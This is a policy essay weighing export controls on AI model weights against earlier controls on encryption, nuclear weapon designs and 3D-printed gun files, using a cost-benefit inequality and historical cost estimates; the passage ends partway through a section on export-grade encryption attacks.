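# General-purpose model weights and the cost of restricting them

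## Weapon designs, encryption and model weights: what each is used for and how states restrict it

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and modify the model. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China both moved to use export controls to restrict the transfer of such files to foreigners, the United States through a rule it later withdrew and China through a draft. States first created export controls for weapons and later extended them to civilian goods with military uses.

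Few people have a legitimate use for a missile design, so keeping one secret deprives the public of little. Large language models (AI models, trained mostly on text, that answer questions and write prose and computer code) are used in almost every kind of office work, so restricting their weights affects those users as well as the spies and criminals the government is targeting. The closest earlier case is encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. The United States licensed encryption exports much as it licensed arms exports until 1996, when the Clinton administration loosened the controls, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. A technology's breadth of use, meaning the number, variety and value of its legitimate uses, plausibly affects the cost of restricting it, how the restriction fares in court and how long political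 support for it lasts.

### What the file contains

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user types in, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the framework, is the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of civilian goods with military potential. A developer first designs the model's architecture, which specifies the operations and how they connect, and writes it as computer code. At that stage the program runs, but its output is mostly meaningless. The developer then trains the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights, each of which determines how much the result of some operation counts.

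For example, an operation might multiply the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 0.5 and −1 and add the products to get −2. If the right answer was 0, the training algorithm raises both weights a little and tries again. The code stays the same, so everything the model learns is stored in the weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At one byte each, a compact but common format, two trillion weights fit on a two-terabyte consumer hard drive.

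Model architectures and supporting code are often public, and rivals can sometimes reverse-engineer those that are secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training a new set of weights, which for the most advanced models takes a large cluster of specialised chips. The weights therefore contain most of what a developer has paid for.

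### Downloading a model and using it over the internet

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its licence is restrictive or its training data is secret. A business can run the downloaded model on its own machines, fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular task) and build it into products. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that this gives the business more control over running costs and over where its data goes, though it may never see the training data and the licence may forbid it to redistribute the model. "Open-weight" is therefore a weaker claim than "open source", which in ordinary software means that anyone may read, change and share the source code.

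With hosted access, the user sends a request through the provider's website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The provider's computers run the model and send back only the answer, so the user never receives the weights. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic, an American AI company, disabled two of its models for every customer on 12 June 2026, the day it received a government order, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Some developers publish a model's weights and also sell access through a cloud service to customers who don't want to run the model themselves.

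*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A copy of a weights file is exact, costs almost nothing to make, and runs without contacting the company that trained the model, so nobody can switch it off remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the same point about theft, observing that stolen weights can go anywhere in the world instantly. After a release, the developer can still take down its own download page, set stricter terms for the next version, or sue a firm that breaches the licence. But these steps do not remove copies from private drives, and a lawsuit only works against someone with a known address and something to lose.

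Once a model's weights are released, a government that wants to limit their use has to restrict something other than the file, such as access to chips. The largest models need many advanced chips to run at a useful speed, so a person with two terabytes of weights and only a laptop can do very little with them. Khawam holds that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### What people do with each

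Engineers use the drawings of a guided missile or a nuclear warhead to build and maintain the weapons, and defence planners use them to work out countermeasures. Nearly everyone with a lawful reason to do these things works for a government or a contractor it supervises. The exceptions include historians and arms-control inspectors, who want some of the same documents, and the physics overlaps with that of power reactors and satellite launchers. Still, the lawful users are few enough that a ministry can license them individually.

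Encryption protects card payments, private messages and medical records. It also lets drug rings and foreign armies hide their communications from police and intelligence services. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and nothing in the program distinguishes between them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security itself identified both benefits and risks of model weights. The benefits it named included faster pharmaceutical work, better climate modelling and personal tutoring in many subjects. The risks included support for offensive hacking, mass surveillance, and models that give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting they would need to make chemical or biological weapons. Tutoring in chemistry and troubleshooting a synthesis draw on much of the same knowledge, so the benefits and risks are hard to separate.

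The usefulness of a copy also varies. A warhead drawing is of little use without fissile material and a workshop. A competent programmer can write a working version of an encryption method from a published paper. Recreating a model's weights from a published description also requires the training data and chips, but a copy of the file works immediately on suitable hardware. Critics of encryption controls could argue that foreigners would write the software themselves. That argument applies to weights only where foreign developers can train comparable models. The Straits Times reported that Chinese companies were closing much of the gap with the American leaders in 2026.

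### Dual-use and general-purpose

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) takes its definition of dual-use technology from the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology that has civilian applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. One of the paper's examples is satellite internet. SpaceX sent 5,000 terminals to Ukraine at the start of the war in 2022, and they were later used in combat.

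The definition is a yes-or-no test. A specialised valve with a dozen civilian buyers passes it, and so does a language model with millions of users, although a ban on one would cost vastly more than a ban on the other. Economists have a concept that captures more of the difference. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies*, reserved that name for technologies that meet three criteria:

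- wide use: the technology spreads through a large part of the economy;
- continuing improvement: it keeps getting better, long after its first applications;
- complementary innovation: it makes research and invention more productive in the industries that adopt it, and their inventions in turn raise the demand for better versions of it.

General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, are widely used, keep improving and lead to complementary innovations. Missile designs fail the first test because they have few uses. Encryption is widely used, and online banking and shopping depend on it, though it is arguably a component of computing rather than a general-purpose technology of its own. AI models as a class seem to fit all three criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited striking gains over a decade in reasoning, coding, and image and voice recognition,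 and fine-tuning is a very direct form of complementary innovation.

The label describes the class, though, and may not fit every file in it. A model trained only to pick out vehicles in aerial photographs is about as narrow in use as the valve. Any argument about "model weights" that relies on breadth of use applies only to the weights of general models.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, or requires a licence for it. Most export controls start from a list. The United States has two relevant lists, according to Cremean. The State Department administers the Munitions List, which covers weapons, under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Commerce Control List, which covers civilian items that could serve as weapons or help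 to make them, under the 2018 Act. China has one list for technologies and another for goods, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Governments revise these lists often. China added algorithms to its technology list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its American business was sold to a US company.

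A firm that wants to sell a data-centre chip abroad can check it against the thresholds for advanced chips in entry 3A090.a of the Commerce Control List. As the Bureau of Industry and Security gave it in January 2025, the entry covers a chip with a "total processing performance" (roughly, a score for computing speed) of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip that scores at least 1,600 if its "performance density", which relates the score to the chip's area, is 5.92 or more. The entry therefore covers a chip that scores 5,000 whatever its size, and one that scores 2,000 only if its area is small enough. It doesn't cover a chip that scores 1,500.

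If the chip is on the list, whether the firm needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who will use it. Officials may grant the licence, grant it with conditions such as security measures at the buyer's data centre, or refuse it. For some sales they start from a presumption of denial. Other sales need no application because they fall under a licence exception, usually for close allies or small quantities.

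Export controls generally exempt software on unrestricted retail sale, basic scientific research and information in the public domain, according to a guide to how the rules apply to AI from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute for research on peace and arms control. Catch-all controls require a licence even for unlisted items if they are destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

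Emailing a file abroad counts as an export, and under American law so does passing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. It is less clear whether hosted access counts. Export-control experts who commented on the June 2026 order said that the regulations do not cover remote access to a model, according to The Straits Times. File transfers are also hard to police because customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect. SIPRI notes that enforcement depends on tools such as specialised audits with digital forensics.

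Export controls already take breadth of use into account, although the rules don't call it that. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on common control lists, "technology" includes blueprints, formulae and engineering designs, and SIPRI thinks it could conceivably include a trained model. But the control applies only where the information is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and the general rule for software similarly depends on whether someone "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. A missile blueprint easily meets such a test, but a basic machine-learning algorithm usually doesn't because it has so many applications, even when the finished model that uses it is controlled. If a contractor labels its own battlefield images to train a targeting model, an official can cite that work as evidence of intent, but there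 is no such evidence for a general model that an army buys off the shelf.

SIPRI concludes that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Apart from using catch-all rules, a state that wants to restrict the weights of a general-purpose model therefore has to write a control-list entry specifically for weights. The United States did so in January 2025, and China proposed to in October 2026.

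### Outline of events

- **1976:** Congress passes the Arms Export Control Act, under which the State Department licenses encryption exports as munitions.
- **1993:** The Clinton administration announces the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain.
- **1996:** The same administration loosens the export controls on encryption.
- **2000:** The Commerce Department drops most remaining licence requirements for retail encryption products.
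- **July 2024:** A Commerce Department agency advises against restricting the open-weight models then available, as CEPA reports.
- **January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security adds an entry for certain closed model weights. In May it announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.
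- **1 July 2026:** Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department has lifted those controls.
- **16 October 2026:** China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some model weights. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still describe a proposal on 3 December.
- **19 November 2026:** The United States formally deletes its entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

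## How the number of legitimate uses enters the case for a restriction

A government that restricts a technology prevents some harm and gives up some legitimate use. An inequality sets the two side by side. Over a year, a restriction is worth its cost if

e × p × L > N × v + K

The symbols stand for the following:

- e: the share of the misuse that the restriction prevents, from 0 to 1;
- p: the probability that, without the restriction, someone uses the technology to cause the harm in a given year;
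- L: the loss if that happens, in money;
- N: the number of legitimate uses that the restriction affects;
- v: the average value that each of those uses loses in a year, compared with the best alternative left to the user;
- K: the yearly cost of enforcement.

The left-hand side is the expected saving and the right-hand side is the cost. Breadth of use appears only in the cost, as N, which is multiplied by v. Restricting a technology with millions of users may therefore have a low cost if nearly all of them have a good substitute.

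This example uses round figures that are not estimates. Restricting a model's weights costs legitimate users $10 billion a year, the harm would cost $1 trillion, the restriction prevents half of the misuse, and enforcement is free. If p is the annual probability of the harm without the restriction, the expected saving is 0.5 × p × $1 trillion a year, which equals $10 billion when p is 2%. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if the harm is more likely than about once in fifty years. If hosted access preserves 90% of the value that users would otherwise lose, the cost falls to $1 billion a year and the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, or about once in five hundred years.

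The result is just as sensitive to e. If so many copies already circulate that the restriction prevents only 5% of the misuse, the break-even probability in the $10 billion case rises from 2% to 20%.

### An article on the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. They offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

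In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the technical passages of an article on the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. Judge Warren found no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. In the inequality, N was close to zero. He thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and skilled scientists. But it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and so speed up its programme. Only five countries had the weapon at the time, some 26 years after the first American test.

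The judge never put a number on that risk. He relied on a "disparity of risk", meaning that a later court could correct a mistake against the magazine but nobody could undo one that led to thermonuclear war. The public lost so little from the deletions that he hardly needed a number. If they cost the public $10 million a year, and L and e stay at $1 trillion and one half, the break-even probability is 0.002%, or one in fifty thousand.

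The near-zero N leaves out the harm the order could do as a precedent. The judge believed it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history, and it could affect articles that have nothing to do with bombs. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle out of court, saw dangers to both non-proliferation and press freedom. It also suggested that a field such as recombinant DNA might one day produce methods of destruction too dangerous to publish while raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

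The restriction failed on e. Other newspapers published the secret information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine had argued from the start that any diligent person could find the material, but the judge had found concepts in the article that were not public. Whoever was right in March, the order against one magazine did not stop other publications, and by autumn it could prevent almost nothing.

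### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a non-profit that promotes access to firearms, began posting gun files online in 2012. The files let almost anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol or the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, as the Fifth Circuit recounted in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). The lower receiver is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and a home-made one has no serial number for the police to trace.

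In May 2013 the State Department asked the group to remove the files, reasoning that posting them where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting technical data on munitions. The group complied, but The Pirate Bay and similar sites went on sharing copies. The group then sued for the right to post its files, including new ones, without prior approval.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the restriction in force while the suit continued. It accepted that the government's interest in national security could outweigh the plaintiffs' "very strong constitutional rights". Part of its reasoning, which resembled Judge Warren's, was that if it lifted the restriction and later changed its mind, the new files "would remain online essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp, *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016).

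A printed pistol can do far less damage than a hydrogen bomb, but some criminal will very probably make one in any given year, so p is close to 1 and the argument is about the size of the yearly loss. The value of e was close to zero for the files on The Pirate Bay and higher for the files that the group had not yet posted. The lawful users are mostly hobbyists, who far outnumber lawful readers of bomb designs but are still a small part of the public. Their main complaint was about a right, which v captures poorly because it is an amount of money.

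The federal restriction has outlasted several changes of policy. In 2018, the State Department settled with the group and agreed to take certain files off the Munitions List. Litigation delayed the change until May 2021, when the files moved to the Commerce Department's less strict rules. Posting a ready-to-print gun file online still required a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

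New Jersey went further in 2018 by making it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The court accepted that code can be protected speech but held that the group had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). The group asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in August 2026, according to Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

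### Separating the harmful use from the rest

The printers that make guns also make jewellery, toys and car parts. A ban on 3D printers would have affected all of those uses, but officials never needed one because each product has its own file. The State Department restricted only the files that direct the milling machine sold by Defense Distributed to cut a weapon part, not the machine or its manual. The 2021 licence requirement is similarly narrow. It covers files that software can turn, with little or no further work, into instructions for making a complete gun or its frame or receiver.

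Separability is the extent to which a government can restrict a harmful use without restricting the legitimate ones. It determines which uses count towards N. 3D printing as a whole has a very large N, but for a rule confined to gun files, N includes only the people who want gun files. Similarly, the government sought to suppress only a few technical passages of the Morland article and left the magazine free to print its argument. A government can therefore restrict the dangerous part of a broad technology with little loss to legitimate users if that part is easy to separate from the rest.

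Criminals and banks rely on the same encryption programs, so N is the whole range of lawful uses. Unlike the harm from a bomb, the harm from encryption is spread over many investigations and interceptions that fail each year, and there is little doubt that some will. According to CEPA, the controls were loosened in 1996 because they left innocent users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, while there was little evidence that they achieved their goals. In terms of the inequality, N × v was substantial and e was low.

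As with encryption, the same file of model weights serves both harmful and legitimate uses. A government might restrict only the models with the most dangerous abilities, or a developer might try to remove those abilities before release, and the cost then depends on how well that works. With weights, unlike with encryption, many users can keep most of what they want through hosted access. This lowers v, but by less for a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company.

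People who wrote to the Commerce Department about open weights in early 2024 often disputed different terms of the inequality. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* summarises their comments. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, warned that controls could limit innovation without measurably reducing risk, a claim that N × v is high and e is low. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought e could be substantial because Chinese laboratories were downloading models that American chip controls might have stopped them from training.

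Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security based its argument on L and separability. It wanted the government to prepare controls only for models with worrying biological capabilities, but not to impose them at once. The government would first ask whether similar models were readily available from sources that the United States and its allies could not control. This seems the most careful of the three positions, since it keeps N small and checks e before any controls take effect, but it assumes that officials can identify the worrying models in time.

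### Breadth of use and arms control

Political scientists have studied the related question of why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies by treaty but not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapons technologies over 29 historical episodes and classifies each episode by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on whether the two kinds of equipment differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by the range of uses and by marginal cost, both taken from the economics of general-purpose technologies. Their "integration" is therefore fairly close to N.

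Vaynman and Volpe argue that if military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, each side needs inspectors on the ground to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one weapon can also learn about other weapons and commercial secrets. States can usually manage one of these problems, but when both arise, any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating also reveals too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

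| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: states agreed limits | Nuclear technology: states agreed limits with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits with few or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology after 1970: states considered limits but agreed none |

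Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked for inspections, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. In space technology, by contrast, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

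The evidence for the dead zone is thinner than the size of the data set suggests, because only five episodes fall into it. For one of these, the motor vehicle, the data set contains no agreement or attempt at one. In another, biology since 1953, states did sign a ban, but without a way to verify it. That leaves cyber weapons, drones and space.

Wide civilian use alone does not seem to prevent a technology from being restricted. Chemicals are used throughout the economy, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection regime. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the niche role of chemical weapons in armed forces, which meant that inspectors could learn little about other weapons. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on the inspections, but they did not prevent the treaty.

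Vaynman and Volpe leave encryption out of their data because they exclude technologies that merely support weapons. They do discuss AI, and expect it to fall into the dead zone, where attempts to control it by treaty would face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states try to manage how others use such technologies instead of whether others possess them, and concede that this means responding only after the damage is done.

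That forecast does not apply directly to export controls, because a government that forbids its own companies to send weights abroad needs no foreign inspectors. The dilemma over inspection does arise if the United States and China try to restrict weights together. If they cannot do so, each country's controls leave the other's models available, which lowers e for both.

### When the loss is very large

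Having more legitimate uses raises the cost of restricting a model, but it doesn't reduce the harm from misuse. If N × v were $1 trillion a year, a hundred times the figure in the earlier example, a restriction that prevented half of the misuse would still be worthwhile if the yearly risk of a $100 trillion loss were above 2%. However large N is, a large enough L outweighs it. Listing the uses of open weights is therefore not enough to answer someone who fears an engineered pandemic.

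A model with more legitimate uses may also do more harm, because the generality that lets it help with tax returns, software and chemistry homework also gives it more ways to help a criminal. N and p × L may then rise together, so a long list of legitimate uses is weak evidence of which side of the inequality is larger.

The opposite mistake is to let L alone decide the case. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate p, and estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more with no evidence to decide between them. If the yearly probability is 0.01% instead of 2%, the loss needed to justify the original $10 billion cost rises from $1 trillion to $200 trillion. If L has no upper limit, the inequality will justify restricting almost anything that someone can connect with the end of civilisation. Judge Warren's argument from disparity of risk has this weakness,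 although it mattered little in his case because the restriction did so little harm.

A large L also cannot justify a restriction that doesn't work, because the test multiplies L by e. A restriction may even cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. The Center for a New American Security acknowledged that cutting rivals off from American models might speed up the development of their own. A restriction that passes the test must still be compared with other policies. If limits on access to chips would prevent the same misuse with a tenth of the burden on legitimate users, the government should prefer them, even though restricting the weights would also be better than doing nothing.

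### Counting only what a release adds

If a terrorist could get the same help from a search engine, keeping a model's weights secret would prevent very little. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, built its July 2024 report on open weights around this point. President Biden had ordered the report in an executive order the year before. It concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, and it counted only "marginal" risks and benefits, which had to meet three conditions:

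- The risk or benefit differs in size between models with widely available weights and models without them. If a hosted model gives the same dangerous advice just as readily, the advice is not a marginal risk of open weights.
- It is greater for these models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
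- It comes from future releases, over and above what models already released make possible.

The conditions apply equally to benefits, so a use that hosted access serves just as well does not count in favour of openness. The term v in the inequality reflects the same comparison. For harms, the conditions mean that a government cannot blame open weights for everything AI can do, or expect a new rule to stop what existing copies already allow. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

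The third condition has a weakness if officials apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open model is slightly more useful to a bomb-maker than the last. Each release adds only a small risk and so meets the condition, but ten releases together add a risk that the government would have refused from a single release. Officials could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as the models available in a particular year, but they would then also be counting dangers that would exist without the new release.

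NTIA recognised a more immediate difficulty with timing. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so their findings provide a baseline but relatively little information about the next model. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the release, when it is too late to recall the file. The French company Mistral AI, for example, had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take it down.

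Based on the evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA called for monitoring open models rather than imposing mandatory restrictions, but left restrictions available for later. It wanted the government to measure how long open models take to gain a capability after it appears in the leading proprietary models, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. If the lag is a year, officials have about a year to test a dangerous capability behind a company's interface before anyone can download it. If it shrinks to a few weeks, they would have to decide on restrictions with very little evidence.

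## What encryption export controls cost and what they achieved

Several groups tried to estimate what the encryption controls of the 1990s cost American industry. The benefits were harder to estimate because they went mainly to intelligence agencies and many of the details were secret.

### The rules for a 1990s product

*The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, 1998) reports that encryption exports counted as munitions until November 1996, when President Clinton put the Commerce Department in charge of them. The rules for a product depended mostly on the length of its key, the string of ones and zeros that locks and unlocks the data. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that software with 40-bit keys and one of two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4, qualified automatically for the Commerce Department's less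 restrictive list. Makers could usually export such software without asking permission first.

In the 1970s, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys that much of the world's banking relied on. Reinsch (1996), an under secretary of commerce, told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that the government generally allowed exports of DES products only to financial institutions. Other applications to export strong encryption needed a case-by-case decision. The National Research Council found that these decisions sometimes took many months or even years, while a company and its customer could agree on a sale in days or weeks.

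The rules put some products on a less restrictive list, including those that confirmed a user's identity or detected tampering without hiding any data, and those built only for bank transactions. The strict controls applied to encryption used to keep data confidential, which hospitals want for legitimate reasons and spies also want.

A company could make two versions of its product, as Netscape and Microsoft did with their web browsers, which had 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. It could also avoid making two versions by selling a weaker one everywhere. No law limited the strength of encryption inside the United States, but Americans still lost some protection because of the export controls. The National Research Council found that many companies weakened their domestic products because they also wanted to sell them abroad.

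In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they agreed to develop "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a spare key. Until 1998 the administration promoted encryption stronger than 56 bits only if it included key recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. It dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products that year, and in January 2000 it replaced most of the remaining limits with lighter rules for retail products.

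### Key lengths

An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that a single workstation had found a 40-bit key in about a week. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so it would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, which is about 1,260 years on the same workstation.

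An eavesdropper with money can use many computers at once or build one designed to find keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a custom machine that cost less than $250,000. The table applies the speeds of the workstation and the custom machine to all three key lengths, assuming each search covers the same share of possible keys.

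| Key length | Number of keys | One workstation, 1996 | Custom machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 week | 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 1,260 years | 56 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10²⁴ years | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

The National Research Council expected DES to remain "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could afford a search of every possible key. Two years later, a non-profit completed such a search. The committee knew that any fixed key length gets weaker over time. It assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months, so each extra bit adds about 18 months of protection.

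Foreign companies advertised the fact that American export-strength encryption had been broken. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a British firm, JCP Computer Services, telling customers that an "amateur attack" had broken it in 56 hours.

### Estimates of the lost sales

The highest annual estimate came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, an industry group of 13 large technology companies. It forecast that American firms would lose as much as 30% of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000, according to a news report that Bridges (1996) forwarded to a mailing list. That is at most $60 billion. A San Francisco Examiner item reposted by DRG (1996) presented this maximum as the actual cost in its headline, *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*.

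Encryption software made up only 1–3% of the software market, according to Reinsch. So the forecast loss of 30% of all system sales is plausible only if many customers who can't get strong encryption buy the whole system from someone else. The companies behind the forecast wanted to sell more abroad, which gave them an interest in assuming this.

The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, finished a joint study of the question in July 1995. Commerce officials collected reports from 31 embassies and polled security specialists at ten large companies. NSA codebreakers tested 28 foreign products. The researchers also posted a questionnaire online and mailed it to about 200 firms, but only 36 producers replied. Reinsch called the response disappointing and concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify their losses.

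The study found that the controls' effect on producers of general-purpose software, such as word processors and databases, had been "minimal so far". Nearly all such products with encryption came from the United States. Customers chose spreadsheets for their calculation features, and most of the products already had keys short enough to export. Companies that specialised in security did much worse because their customers wouldn't accept weak products. Many of these companies had never marketed abroad, so they could not estimate their foreign losses.

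The NSA was not a neutral judge of the controls, because they helped it do its job, and 36 volunteers are a poor sample. Still, the finding on general-purpose software contradicts the assumption behind the $60 billion figure, at least for 1995.

By 1998 that finding was out of date for some products. An advisory subcommittee of the President's Export Council reported that business customers for many applications would not buy products without encryption. Its main example, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks couldn't get strong encryption in American browsers, so Brokat sold them software that supplied it. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, and most of the rest was business that American companies might have won. But Brokat was one company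 in one niche, and its success amounts to far less than a 30% loss of all computer sales.

In a broader estimate published in April 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the cost of the administration's encryption policy at $35 billion or more over five years. Its main author described this as the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry, according to *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998). *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reported, with some scepticism, an upper figure of $96 billion, or $140 billion with the cost of a key escrow system. A student project at Stanford University lists the components of the total: lost software sales, lost sales of network equipment, weaker confidence in online commerce, and spillovers to other industries. Each component requires an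 assumption about what customers would have bought without the controls, and the $96 billion figure is almost three times the $35 billion one.

Even an exact count of lost sales would overstate the loss to the country. Suppose an American firm loses a $100 sale that would have taken $80 of labour and materials. If the workers and suppliers find equally valuable work elsewhere, the economy loses only $20. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* makes this point and estimates the loss from all American export controls in recent years at $500 million to $14 billion. The Economic Strategy Institute's range for encryption alone averages $7 billion to $19 billion a year. Part of the gap may reflect slower long-term growth, which the Congressional Research Service excluded because it was far more uncertain. Still, the gap is a reason to treat even the institute's lower figure as high.

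### What foreigners could buy instead

In May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. The team found the 149 additional products in three weeks, so the full number was probably larger. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The funding matters less than it would for a forecast, because an appendix lists the products and anyone could check them.

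A count of products doesn't measure how many people used them or how well they worked. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996) reported that some foreign products gave less protection than their makers advertised. Based on the products their laboratory had obtained since 1993, Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, with poor ones in both groups. But Reinsch acknowledged that foreign products labelled as strong took business from American firms whether or not the label was true.

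Some foreign software also removed the limit from American products. Baltimore Technologies, a company based in London and Dublin, sold a program that rerouted a 40-bit browser's traffic and encrypted it with 128-bit keys, so a bank in Frankfurt could keep its American browser and still have strong encryption. American companies got around the rules by buying foreign expertise and keeping it abroad, where they could ship products under looser controls.

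### The settings that outlived the rules

The protocols that secure web connections included weak "export-grade" settings to comply with the export rules. Many website operators kept these settings on to support old software long after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers published two attacks that exploited these settings.

The first, called FREAK, exploits short public keys. A browser and a website use a public key to agree on the secret key for their connection. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table because an attacker doesn't need to try every possibility. With the common RSA method, the attacker only needs to factor the key, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product it contains. Export-grade RSA keys had only 512 bits.

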